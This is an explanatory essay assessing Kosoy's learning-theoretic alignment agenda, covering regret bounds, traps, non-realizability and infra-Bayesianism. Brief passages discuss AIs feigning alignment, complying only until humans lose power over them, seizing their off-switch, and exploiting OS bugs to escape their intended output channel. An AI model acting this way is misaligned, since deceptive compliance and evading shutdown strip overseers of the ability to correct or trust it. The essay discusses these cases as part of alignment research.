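# The research value of the learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment

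## What the learning-theoretic agenda is

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the ends people want them to pursue. Vanessa Kosoy, who now leads a small research group called CORAL, first described it in 2018. The agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It draws mainly on learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computation a learner needs to do well. Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that researchers could use such a theory to model an AI system and prove, under stated assumptions, that the design is or isn't aligned.

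Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work on the learning-theoretic agenda still lay ahead. She was fairly optimistic that it would lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time. Readers who commented on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagreed about its value for alignment. One thought the programme underrated, and suggested that if AI systems come to do alignment research in bulk, they should work on Kosoy's open problems, among other things. Another replied that idealized safety theory like this is overrated compared with plans that rely on automating research. Progress within the mathematics can't settle the dispute, because a programme like this could produce correct theorems for decades without any of them bearing on a real system. Judging its value requires looking at what the theorems assume and what they conclude, which takes a few definitions.

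### Policies, environments and regret

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and seeing what reward follows. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, from May 2025, sets out the version the agenda uses. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The *history* is the record of actions and observations so far. An *environment* is a function that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. A *policy* takes a history and gives a probability for each possible next action.

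A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose which of two levers to pull first. If the left lever pays out 70% of the time, the history "left lever, no payout" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If each observation has a reward attached, the policy has an expected total reward in that environment.

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts from a *hypothesis class*, the set of environments it can consider, and usually from a *prior*, a probability distribution over that class. *Regret* measures how much expected reward the agent loses by not knowing its environment. It is the expected reward of the best policy for that environment minus the expected reward of the policy the agent follows.

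Learning theorists call the levers arms, after the arm of a slot machine. Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Someone who knew this would always pull the better arm, so each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 on average by comparison. An agent that pulls the worse arm 50 times therefore has regret 50 × 0.4 = 20, whether it plays 200 rounds or 200,000.

A single regret figure like this means little unless we know how regret grows with the number of rounds, N. If it grows like the square root of N, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, which is 0.01 per round and corresponds to roughly 250 pulls of the worse arm. After a million rounds it is about 1,000, or 0.001 per round. The average loss shrinks towards zero, and in this sense the agent has learned which arm is better. An agent that always picks an arm at random loses 0.2 per round on average, so its regret is about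 2,000 after 10,000 rounds and 200,000 after a million. Its regret grows linearly with N because it never learns to favour the better arm.

Linear regret can also come from an agent that seems to learn but stops gathering evidence too soon. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and otherwise give nothing. The agent tries each arm once, then stays with whichever gave the reward, tossing a coin if they tied. The worse arm alone gives a reward with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The arms tie with probability 0.42, and the coin picks the worse arm in half of those ties. So the agent settles on the worse arm 30% of the time, and its expected regret is about 0.12 per round for as long as it plays.

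A *regret bound* is a theorem that regret stays below a stated limit, for example some constant times the square root of N, for every hypothesis in the class. The bound has to cover every hypothesis because an agent can do well under one of them by luck. An agent that always pulls the left arm has no regret if the left arm is better, but if the right arm is better, its regret grows by 0.4 every round. An agent can meet a bound that covers both cases only by responding to evidence.

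A hypothesis class is *learnable* if some way of choosing policies drives the average regret to zero in every environment in the class. Kosoy and her collaborators mostly work with agents that act indefinitely, so they weight the reward at step t by (1 − γ)γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so the total reward lies between 0 and 1 if each reward does. With γ = 0.9999, the agent looks ahead about 10,000 steps. Learnability then means that some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1.

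Averaging regret over the prior gives *Bayesian regret*. Because regret is never negative, a low average also limits the regret under each hypothesis. If Bayesian regret is 0.001, for example, a hypothesis with prior weight 0.1 can have regret of at most 0.01. For a learnable class, doing well on average goes with doing well in each possible world once the agent is patient enough. If the class isn't learnable, an agent's average performance can be very different from its performance in some of those worlds.

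### Traps

The simplest class of environments that no agent can learn has two members. In Kosoy's example, the agent chooses once between actions A and B. In one environment, A leads to a state with reward 0 forever and B leads to a state with reward 1 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped.

Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p. Its expected loss is a share p of the achievable reward in the environment where A is the bad choice, and a share 1 − p in the other. These shares add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. Every policy therefore has an expected loss of at least half the achievable reward in one of the two environments. Patience doesn't help, because the agent can't find out which environment it is in until it is too late to use the information.

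The state with reward 0 is a *trap*. An agent that enters it can never again approach the best achievable reward. A Bayesian agent can still choose the action with the higher expected reward. If its prior gives 60% to the world where A is good, it picks A and expects a reward of 0.6. But in the other 40% of cases it gets 0 forever, even if a theorem guarantees its average performance.

Real life is full of traps (Kosoy mentions jumping off a cliff), and the presence of other agents makes them more common, since people remember what one did to them. Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning assume there are no traps. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that people manage by forming theories that predict where the danger lies, then running the easiest safe test, such as poking a strange object with a stick. This works, but only in worlds where harmless experiments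 carry information about harmful ones, and in the two-environment example no such experiment exists. A theory that handles traps has to specify which worlds offer safe evidence, or bring in help from somebody who already knows the environment.

### Realizability

So far we have measured the agent only against environments in its own hypothesis class. A problem is *realizable* if the true environment is in that class, and *non-realizable* otherwise. Ordinary regret bounds cover only the realizable case.

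An agent smaller than its world can't assume that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. The agent has to compute with many hypotheses at once, so each must take less computation than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, the hardware it runs on and any other agents. An exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would include the model of the world, and so on. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". She also gave an everyday example, which is that nobody can tell you what you are about to do, because you might listen and do the opposite.

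A missing hypothesis can do very little harm, or it can cause mistakes that persist however much data the agent sees. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay to the same series as the reinforcement learning text, considers an agent that believes it is watching tosses of a biased coin and estimates the bias from the record. If the real sequence alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half. The agent is wrong about the mechanism, but its estimate is still a tolerable summary. Suppose instead that the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven tosses the agent has seen five heads, so by the usual formula, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), it gives the next head a probability of two thirds. The next eight tosses are all tails. By the end of that run the agent leans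 towards tails, but the next sixteen tosses are heads. More data doesn't help, because each mistake lasts twice as long as the one before.

A reader of the essay objected that learning a thing is different from simulating it. Suppose the only two hypotheses are that a black box reports the size of the largest fully connected group of nodes in a network, or that it reports the size of the largest group with no connections between its nodes. Both quantities are very hard to compute in general, but a single query can distinguish the hypotheses. Given a network in which every node is connected to every other, the box will report the number of nodes under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. The reply in the same discussion accepted the example but denied that it helps, because a hypothesis class broad enough to be useful, which someone could specify and an agent could feasibly learn,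 is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. This seems right to me as a practical judgement. It is weaker than an impossibility theorem, but it is enough to support the case for a theory of non-realizable learning.

### AIXI and the five gaps

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts without knowing what environment it is in and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Its prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, favours short programs by halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length. AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected utility. Kosoy regards it as a useful toy model, and the foundational part of her agenda is an attempt to fix five things that are wrong with it or missing from it.

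The most obvious problem is computation. No computer can run AIXI, and limiting the running time of its programs generally yields an agent that is computable but far too slow in practice. Researchers have efficient learning algorithms for small Markov decision processes, environments in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. But for a generic Markov decision process, the computation they need grows with the number of states, and a hundred objects with ten possible states each have 10^100 combined states. Kosoy wants a *frugal universal prior*, one that is rich enough for the real world, favours simple hypotheses, and is still learnable with feasible computation, but nobody has yet written one down.

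AIXI also lacks guarantees for the actual world, because it does best only on average over an enormous collection of possible worlds. Traps and non-realizability are both obstacles to a stronger guarantee. (AIXI isn't computable, so its own class of worlds excludes any that contain a second AIXI.) Kosoy adds a third difficulty, which arises even without traps. For example, a terminal might give a reward only for the right 40-bit password and otherwise let the agent start again. Describing this environment takes little more than the 40 bits themselves, but the agent has to try, on average, half of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible passwords, so its regret is far out of proportion to the information it lacks. Any realistic bound has to treat a random password differently from a law of nature, although the agent starts out knowing neither.

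AIXI's utility depends on its own observations, but people care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria. Kosoy objects to the obvious fix, which is to score each stream of observations by the expected value of the unobserved thing. This blends many possible universes into one number, when a guarantee should concern the universe the agent is in. Two agents with different sensors would also have preferences about different things, which is a problem for a theory meant to get an AI to share a person's values.

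A related fault is the agent's privileged viewpoint, which Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that turns the agent's actions into its observations. Physicists' equations, by contrast, are simple when they describe particles and fields, and would be far more complicated if they had to describe the colour at each point on somebody's retina.

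The last gap concerns recognizing agents. AIXI describes what an ideal agent would do with a given utility function. Alignment also requires solving the reverse problem of working out whether a person, or something that has formed inside a trained system, is an agent and what it wants. This is difficult because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued on such grounds that behaviour alone can't reveal what somebody wants. Kosoy thinks it can, and has proposed a measure of agency that accounts for the complexity of the supposed utility function.

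### From the 2018 statement to CORAL

Infra-Bayesianism, the agenda's best-known product, came two years after the agenda was first stated. Kosoy developed the theory with Alex Appel for agents whose hypotheses leave some matters open. A sequence of posts introduced it in August 2020, according to the dated list at *Infra-Bayesianism*. An extension aimed at the privileged viewpoint, infra-Bayesian physicalism, followed in November 2021. The 2023 status report gathered the problems into the list above and described a proposal for how an AI could learn and act on its user's values.

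More conventional learning theory followed. In 2024, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* extended the multi-armed bandit problem to the infra-Bayesian setting. Kosoy's list of posts includes two more papers from 2025, one in April on infra-Bayesian decision-making and one in June on learners that may give several answers at once. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) now carries out the work. In an undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists its current concerns as learning that exploits the world's division into parts, agents that reason about their own computations, and situations with several agents.

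Infra-Bayesianism is the best-known part of the agenda, and people often mistake it for the whole. Kosoy gave that confusion as one of her reasons for writing the 2023 report, in which infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is the third of at least eighteen numbered research directions. There are also other approaches to non-realizable learning, the problem it addresses. One relies on special properties of priors that favour simplicity. Another, agnostic learning, measures the agent against the hypothesis closest to the truth.

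The mistake is still easy to make, because infra-Bayesian ideas recur in Kosoy's proposals on unobserved values, the privileged viewpoint and interactions between agents. She says she doesn't see how to get two of infra-Bayesianism's results by any rival approach. The agenda would lose a good deal if infra-Bayesianism failed, but its success would not by itself produce a frugal universal prior or make traps safe to learn about. An agent in the real world needs both.

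## Why its proponents think alignment needs a theory of agents

Kosoy restricts her theory to agents because she thinks they are both the danger and the remedy. The danger is an AI that builds a detailed model of the world and uses it to plan towards goals that people don't share. The remedy she has in mind is an AI that plans just as well towards goals people do share, and is strong enough to protect them from unaligned AI. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023) she calls this an AI defence system, and allows that it might work by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. It isn't enough for the system to be harmless, because an algorithm that does nothing is harmless too, as she told Will Petillo in an interview about theoretical research.

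### Proofs and their assumptions

A proof of alignment would hold inside a mathematical model. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy grants that this falls short of certainty about a real system, but argues that it narrows the question to whether the model's assumptions are true. Without a proof, the argument for safety is a series of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption. If such an argument has ten steps, each independently 95% likely to be sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If a theorem replaces them with three assumptions at 95% each, the chance rises to about 86%. The gain comes from having fewer assumptions to doubt. A theorem with ten equally doubtful assumptions would be no safer than the informal argument, though it would list them explicitly.

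Kosoy's model for this is cryptography. For the encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, a proof replaces the question of whether the scheme can be broken with the question of whether large numbers can be factored. The recipient picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, N. Anyone can encrypt a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N. Suppose a machine could find a square root of any such remainder. If N is 77, encrypting 10 gives 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. In this arithmetic 23 has four square roots (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the machine receives only the 23, so it may return any of them. If it returns 45, the difference 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77, which reveals the secret primes. The answer 32 works equally well, and after 10 or 67 one tries another number. A machine that breaks the scheme can therefore factor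 N, so if factoring large numbers is infeasible, such a machine is too.

The proof covers an attacker who only sees encrypted messages. An attacker who can get the owner to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choosing can use the owner as the square-root machine and factor N within a few tries by the same calculation. This breaks the system without contradicting the theorem. Kosoy's more everyday example is that a provably secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password.

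Rabin's scheme rests on one precise mathematical assumption, which people have spent decades trying to refute by looking for faster ways to factor. Assumptions about human beings are much harder to test. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) describes an early design of Kosoy's in which the AI can hand decisions to a human. Its guarantee requires that the human never steps into a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action. If someone made 1,000 decisions without a disaster, that record would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disaster rate of about one in 330, and a single disaster would violate the assumption. The computer running the AI raises similar problems, since a guarantee about what the AI sends through its intended output doesn't cover an AI that exploits a bug in the operating system.

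Kosoy proposes starting with strong assumptions that preserve some of the core difficulty, then weakening them. In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, she lists three successive designs. The first requires a user whose most likely action is always the best one. The second requires only a user who sometimes takes the best action and avoids traps, and the third assumes even less. Informal arguments rarely allow this kind of progress. But she expects that checking the final assumptions may take physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and none of these fields can supply an assumption as precise as the difficulty of factoring.

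Byrnes has a different worry, that regret bounds make safety seem suspiciously easy to prove. Such a bound could show that an AI won't seize control of its off-switch because doing so would score badly on its objective. But if advanced learners tend to go wrong in a particular way, and only a special safeguard prevents it, then no theorem can guarantee low regret for a learner without the safeguard. A correct proof would have to cover the safeguard at length, and the regret bounds he had seen looked like ordinary learning theory. He suspects that algorithms simple enough for such proofs are free of the problem but will never become capable enough to matter. In that case, the doubt would shift from safety to an assumption about capability, where it is easy to overlook.

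### Extrapolating without a theory

Kosoy's second reason is that, without an underlying theory, nobody can be confident that experimental results will carry over to new domains, scales, architectures or algorithms. A trend may hold until the system enters a different regime or developers switch to another kind of algorithm. She told Petillo to imagine climate science with a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature but no physics to explain it. People could then argue forever about whether the warming had some other cause.

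Scaling laws are a difficult case for this view because they allow some extrapolation without a theory, even across architectures. They are formulas, fitted to small training runs, that predict how a neural network's error falls as developers add data and computing power. They have held over many orders of magnitude, though there is no agreed theory of why. In her *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy counts them as partial progress towards understanding deep learning, and a commenter on the review adds that different architectures seem to share them in quantitative detail.

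But scaling laws predict average error on data like the training data. In *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. In Kosoy's most persuasive example, which involves no jump in capability, people gradually hand the economy over to AIs that comply because people still have power over them. Every test shows compliance until the AIs no longer need to comply. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because people have power over the AIs in all of those tests.

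Kosoy also describes how AI progress could shift to a faster growth curve. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects fairly gradual progress, has modelled it with the equation dx/dt = x², whose solutions are smooth but become infinite at a finite time. Kosoy suggests taking the larger of two such curves, one for AI that helps research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself. With invented numbers, let the ordinary curve be 1/(20 − t) and the self-improvement curve 1/(10(11 − t)), where t is in years. They meet at year 10, when both equal 0.1. At that point, someone following the ordinary curve would expect progress to become infinite in ten years, but it does so in one. The level doesn't jump at the crossing, though the growth rate rises tenfold. Anyone measuring the self-improving systems separately would have seen them go from 0.033 in year 8 to 0.05 in year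 9. In this model the warning data exist, and theory could give researchers a reason to collect them.

Nobody has settled how smooth progress will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps, is the usual opponent of Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judged that Christiano's predictions had done better than Yudkowsky's, though not by a wide margin. The same commenter reported from a conversation that Christiano now gives a slow takeoff, as he defines it, only a 40% chance. That report is second-hand, but it suggests that even Christiano doesn't take gradual progress for granted.

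Christiano's stronger point, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), is that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. The first doesn't imply the second, so experiments may still teach people something about alignment. Kosoy agrees that experiments are valuable and cites grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and starts to generalize only much later in training. Grokking is a good example of a change of regime, but researchers discovered it by running experiments.

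The extrapolation argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Kosoy's. It implies that when behaviour may change at a threshold, tests need to come with some account of the mechanism. That account could come from a theory of agents or from interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine what goes on inside a network. Kosoy replies that nobody would know whether such tools work without a theory or some other reliable measurement to check them against. This is a fair challenge, although researchers can check a tool on small networks in which they have planted a known behaviour. It remains an open question whether a tool that passes this check can be trusted on a much larger system, so the extrapolation problem applies to the tools as well.

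### Concepts without calculation

Kosoy also thinks the theory would help people who never use it to calculate anything. She points out that it is easier to reason about engines if one knows what heat, work, temperature and entropy are. For example, thermodynamics limits the efficiency of an engine with a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 kelvin to 1 − 300/450, or one third, however well its parts fit together. An engineer who understands this tries to make the boiler hotter before refining the parts.

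The history of engines gives Kosoy's argument less support. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the idea behind the limit on engine efficiency in 1824. Carnot wrongly treated heat as a fluid that nothing creates or destroys, but he still saw that the limit depends on the two temperatures an engine works between. So useful concepts can come after the machines they explain, and from a flawed theory. Engineers could work without the theory because when a boiler burst, others survived to build a better one, but Kosoy fears an AI failure that would leave nobody to learn from it.

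The agenda already has an example of a concept that may be useful without calculation. Christiano argued that the universal prior, which favours simple programs, is vulnerable to *malign hypotheses*, which predict well for a time and then steer the agent towards harm. Kosoy connects this danger to a fault in AIXI called the privileged viewpoint: AIXI measures simplicity from the agent's own position. She says an agent without that bias arguably doesn't have the problem. If she is right, designers know what to change before anyone has computed a bound.

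Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, argues in a review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that by-products like this are worth much less than a provably aligned AI but are far more likely to appear. A commenter on *AI Alignment Metastrategy* doubted even these benefits, writing that it isn't apparent that a mathematically precise notion of agency would help engineers get an actual AI to do what people like, and that psychology and machine learning make progress without rigorous proofs about their central problems. Some learning theorists outside alignment do think a framework is missing. The organisers of TTIC's *Learning in an Agentic World*, a 2026 workshop, want theory to move beyond static prediction and cover systems whose decisions affect the data they later see. This supports the search for better concepts but doesn't establish whether Kosoy's are the right ones.

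### The dilemma about agency

Kosoy has a general argument for why subproblems such as non-realizability matter to alignment. If an AI lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If it has that aspect, its designers don't know why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and a significant unexplained factor is likely to make them miss.

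As it stands, this argument would justify research on almost anything to do with minds. Nobody fully understands humour or boredom, for example, and both seem to be part of how human agents work. But an AI with no sense of humour could presumably still protect a power grid. The claim about weakness holds only for abilities that the defence system requires. Those are hard to list without knowing what the system would do, which Kosoy deliberately leaves open.

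The argument about small targets is also incomplete. Kosoy credits Yudkowsky with the thought that a factor overlooked by a rocket's designers is much more likely to make it explode than to make it more fuel-efficient. That is true, but rockets also reach small targets in unpredicted winds, because a guidance system measures the drift and corrects it. An overlooked factor is dangerous when it acts too fast to correct or when the instruments don't register it. Similarly, breeders changed the temperament of dogs without knowing any genetics, by watching the results and selecting again. Kosoy replies that people bred for friendliness might learn to game the measures. She adds that breeding friendly humans would be easier than aligning superhuman AIs anyway, since friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AIs don't.

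How serious the dilemma is depends on how well feedback works before the first irreversible mistake. Kosoy thinks it works badly. Following Nate Soares, she told Petillo that enough optimization of almost any kind will eventually produce capable agents, but that nothing similar draws them towards human values. If ordinary training does correct for much of what designers don't understand, the dilemma is a minor one.

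In its strongest form, the dilemma is also a problem for an unfinished programme. Suppose ten aspects of agency remain unexplained, and each independently leaves only a 20% chance of hitting the target. The overall chance of success is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Explaining five of them raises it to only about one in 3,000. Almost all the benefit comes from explaining the last few, so anyone who accepts the dilemma has little reason to value half a theory. Ogren's hope for useful by-products makes sense only if partial understanding helps more than this calculation implies.

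A better argument would take one ability at a time and show that a defence system needs it and that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal when it fails. Avoiding traps qualifies, since nobody can safely test an AI by letting it fall into one. Handling non-realizability probably qualifies too, because an AI that guards against other AIs has to reason about systems as complicated as itself. Kosoy says that specific connections like these often exist, but regards the general dilemma as more important. The specific connections are better evidence, because if one turns out to be wrong, the others can still hold.

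### Three routes to use

Researchers would still have to apply a finished theory to real AI systems, and Kosoy described three ways they could do this. They could use it to design new algorithms, different from deep learning, that they understand well enough to prove things about. They could develop a theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, and combine that with the theory of agents. Or they could find idealized algorithms that they can rigorously argue are aligned, and design practical systems by analogy.

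New algorithms would have to compete with neural networks. Kosoy hopes to get the necessary efficiency from compositionality, the fact that the world divides into parts. If a hundred ten-state objects don't affect one another, a learner can treat them separately and learn about only 1,000 states instead of 10^100. Real objects do interact, so researchers have to work out how much of this reduction remains. In her funding proposal, Kosoy suggests that the same work might instead explain why deep learning generalizes as well as it does, which would help the plan to join the two theories.

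That plan also relies on her claim, in a reply to Byrnes, that the average regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must vanish in the limit relative to some natural prior. She includes algorithms that use deep networks. Nobody yet knows how to describe the prior or the rate at which regret vanishes. Until someone does, the claim offers little reassurance, because an algorithm with low average regret can still have high regret in a world to which the prior gives little weight.

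Design by analogy relies least on the mathematics. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each step, it moves one entry a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a finite table, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, because a video game has too many possible screens to list. Adjusting the estimate for one screen now changes the estimates for others, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

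Deep Q-learning often works anyway, and engineers could tell from the game scores when it didn't. They would lack that check on an aligned system built by analogy if no score revealed its failures. The system would be based on the idea behind the proof but would not have the guarantee, which was the main reason to want a proof.

### Where to put the next researcher

Someone could accept much of this and still spend the next year on experiments. Kosoy explains her choice to start with theory in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, where a metastrategy is an approach to reaching a solution in time. She favours a conservative one, which begins by stopping as much other work on AI capabilities as possible. Researchers then develop the theory until they can propose a way of aligning AI with high confidence, ideally leaving the results most useful for capabilities until last. They test the theory in ways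 that would do little harm if it were wrong, return to the mathematics when a test fails, and work up gradually to a defence system.

She contrasts this with an incrementalist plan, which she attributes to the more safety-conscious AI companies. Developers advance capabilities by any means, align the new system, check the result and repeat. Kosoy objects that knowledge of each advance can leak to less careful developers before alignment catches up. The check is also unreliable, because an AI may behave well only to appear aligned, and a sudden advance could make existing alignment techniques useless. Theoretical results can leak too, but she argues that they are dangerous less often and that someone usually still has to turn them into a working system. If attempts to restrain the field fail, theorists will at least not have built the riskiest systems themselves.

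Kosoy thinks that a competent civilization would seriously attempt the theory before anything else, though she concedes that this doesn't prove what our civilization should do. A commenter replied that her plan combines taking more time with relying on mathematics, and that nothing shows that mathematics is the right way to use that time. The objection is sound, because leaks and sudden advances are reasons to go slowly, and a slower programme of experiments on existing systems would also address them.

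Opinion doesn't divide neatly between theorists and experimenters either. Kosoy's *Critical review* groups researchers into "Prosers", who tend to favour experiments and iteration, and "Poets", who place more value on solving problems on paper. She counts herself a Poet and originally counted Yudkowsky as one too. He rejected the label, replying that he doesn't expect paper solutions to work and that humanity should stop and augment its own intelligence before proceeding. But Christiano, her example of a Proser, agrees that a solution that looked workable on paper would put people in a much better position.

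Kosoy's most defensible claim is that additional effort in alignment should go to theory. She told Petillo that theory and experiment should inform each other, but that theory has fallen behind. Her claim could hold even if theory isn't indispensable, but it depends on extra people being able to make a difference, which Soares has doubted for alignment research in general. Kosoy answers that her programme has many open problems that people can work on in parallel, and she wrote in a later update that the shortage was of competent researchers.

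Others who share Kosoy's premises have chosen differently. Soares and Fallenstein set out an earlier theoretical programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. By the time of Kosoy's interview, MIRI had turned to outreach and policy because it thought too little time remained to develop the theory. Kosoy expected to have more time. She wanted to set up an experimental group to work closely with her on the theory's questions but hadn't yet done so, so her own research had little of the exchange with experiment that she recommends.

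## Learning when the true world is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent's prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true environment some positive probability, however small. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then ensures that the agent's predictions come to match the true probabilities of what it observes. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that this holds only for predictions about the policy the agent follows, so the agent may stay wrong about what other policies would have led to. If the prior gives the true environment probability zero, the theorem doesn't apply. Kosoy said on AXRP that some guarantees survive if the environment settles into a stable statistical pattern, but that in the real world everything interesting happens before then.

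An agent that mistakes alternating heads and tails for tosses of a biased coin can guess far worse than its reasonable estimate of the bias would suggest. Suppose it earns 1 for each correct guess and always guesses the face it considers more likely, choosing heads when the two are equally likely. If the sequence starts with tails, the agent guesses heads and is wrong. Having seen one tail, it guesses tails and sees heads. The counts are now level, so it guesses heads again, and the cycle repeats. The agent is wrong every time, whereas choosing its guesses by coin toss would make it right half the time.

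A regret bound over the same hypotheses doesn't help either, because it constrains an agent only in situations that at least one hypothesis makes reasonably likely. An agent could do well on every biased coin except that it gives up for good if the first 20 tosses alternate, starting with tails. No biased coin produces that run with a probability above 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, so this fault adds at most about a millionth of the achievable reward to the agent's regret under any hypothesis. But if the tosses always alternate, starting with tails, the agent loses nearly all of that reward.

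### Two agents that model each other

A larger hypothesis class would fix both examples, since "heads and tails alternate" is an easy hypothesis to add. Other agents are harder to add. Suppose Alice and Bob can each consider only hypotheses that take at most a tenth of their own computation. Then Bob is among Alice's hypotheses only if he uses at most a tenth of her computation, and she is among his only if she uses at most a tenth of his. These conditions can't both hold, and giving either agent a faster computer only makes that agent harder for the other to model. Without such limits, Alice would simulate Bob simulating Alice and never finish, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes. In general, two agents that model each other can't both have the truth among their hypotheses, which researchers call the *grain-of-truth problem*.

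Agents that must predict each other face another obstacle besides computation. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the choices match; otherwise Bob wins. Alice wants to copy Bob, and Bob wants to do the opposite of Alice, so no pair of definite choices lets both predict correctly and respond well. The only stable arrangement is for both to toss fair coins. But once Bob does so, all of Alice's options are equally good, so an agent that picks its best option has no reason to prefer a fair coin.

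### Hypotheses that leave matters open

Infra-Bayesianism changes what counts as a hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel applied imprecise probability, a branch of decision theory that economists also use, to reinforcement learning. Imprecise probability uses a range instead of a single probability. In Kosoy's example, an event's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45, and the agent assigns no probabilities to where in that range it lies. This is called *Knightian uncertainty*.

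An agent can still make decisions with such a range by judging each option by its worst case. If the range is 0.3 to 0.45, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens is worth at least 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't is worth at least 0.55. These values add up to 0.85 rather than 1 because the range is 0.15 wide. The agent would buy the first ticket for less than 0.3 or sell it for more than 0.45, and it prefers not to trade at prices in between.

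When there are more than two outcomes, the range becomes a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its distributions. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, which ensures that a worst case exists. Requiring convexity doesn't change the minimum expected reward, because the expected reward under an average of two distributions lies between the expected rewards under each.

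For an agent that acts, a hypothesis H allows a set of environments. Any policy π produces a probability distribution over histories in each of them, and together these distributions generate a credal set. Three definitions then parallel the ordinary ones:

- The value of π under H is its minimum expected reward over the environments that H allows.
- The best guaranteed value of H is the highest such minimum that any policy achieves.
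- The *infra-Bayesian regret* of π under H is the best guaranteed value minus the value of π.

Suppose a theorem shows that an agent's regret is at most r under every hypothesis H in its class. The agent's minimum expected reward across the environments H allows is then at least the best guaranteed value of H minus r. If the true environment is one of these, the agent's expected reward in it is also at least that high.

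This argument requires only that the true environment be among the environments H allows, so H can describe the world incompletely. Ordinary regret is the special case in which each hypothesis allows a single environment. At the other extreme, a hypothesis that allows every environment is true in every possible world but usually guarantees very little.

Several hypotheses can also be true together, which is impossible when each describes the whole world. One might describe the weather and another the traffic. The bound applies to both, so the agent gets the higher of the two guarantees. Kosoy also puts a prior over the hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, so the agent can give more weight to simple ones.

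### A sequence of bits

Kosoy's usual example is an endless sequence of zeros and ones in which every second bit follows a rule and the rest can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could generate. Suppose the rule is that every odd-numbered bit is zero, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. The hypothesis that the odd bits are zero allows any values for the even bits.

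An agent that knows the rule gets every odd bit right, which is worth 0.5 per step on average. If it always guesses zero on the even bits as well, its worst case is a sequence in which they are all ones, and it earns nothing more. If it tosses a fair coin for each even bit, it gets half of them right on average whatever they are. Its guaranteed total is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 per step. No policy can guarantee more, because the even bits might themselves be fair coin tosses, and then nobody can guess more than half of them. (All this assumes that whatever produces the bits can't foresee the agent's tosses. If it can, it can make every even guess wrong, and the guarantee falls to 0.5.)

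The best guaranteed value is therefore 0.75. An agent that has to learn the rule makes some mistakes while learning it. If its regret bound is 0.02 per step, it earns at least 0.73 on average in every world where odd bits are zero, however complicated the even bits are.

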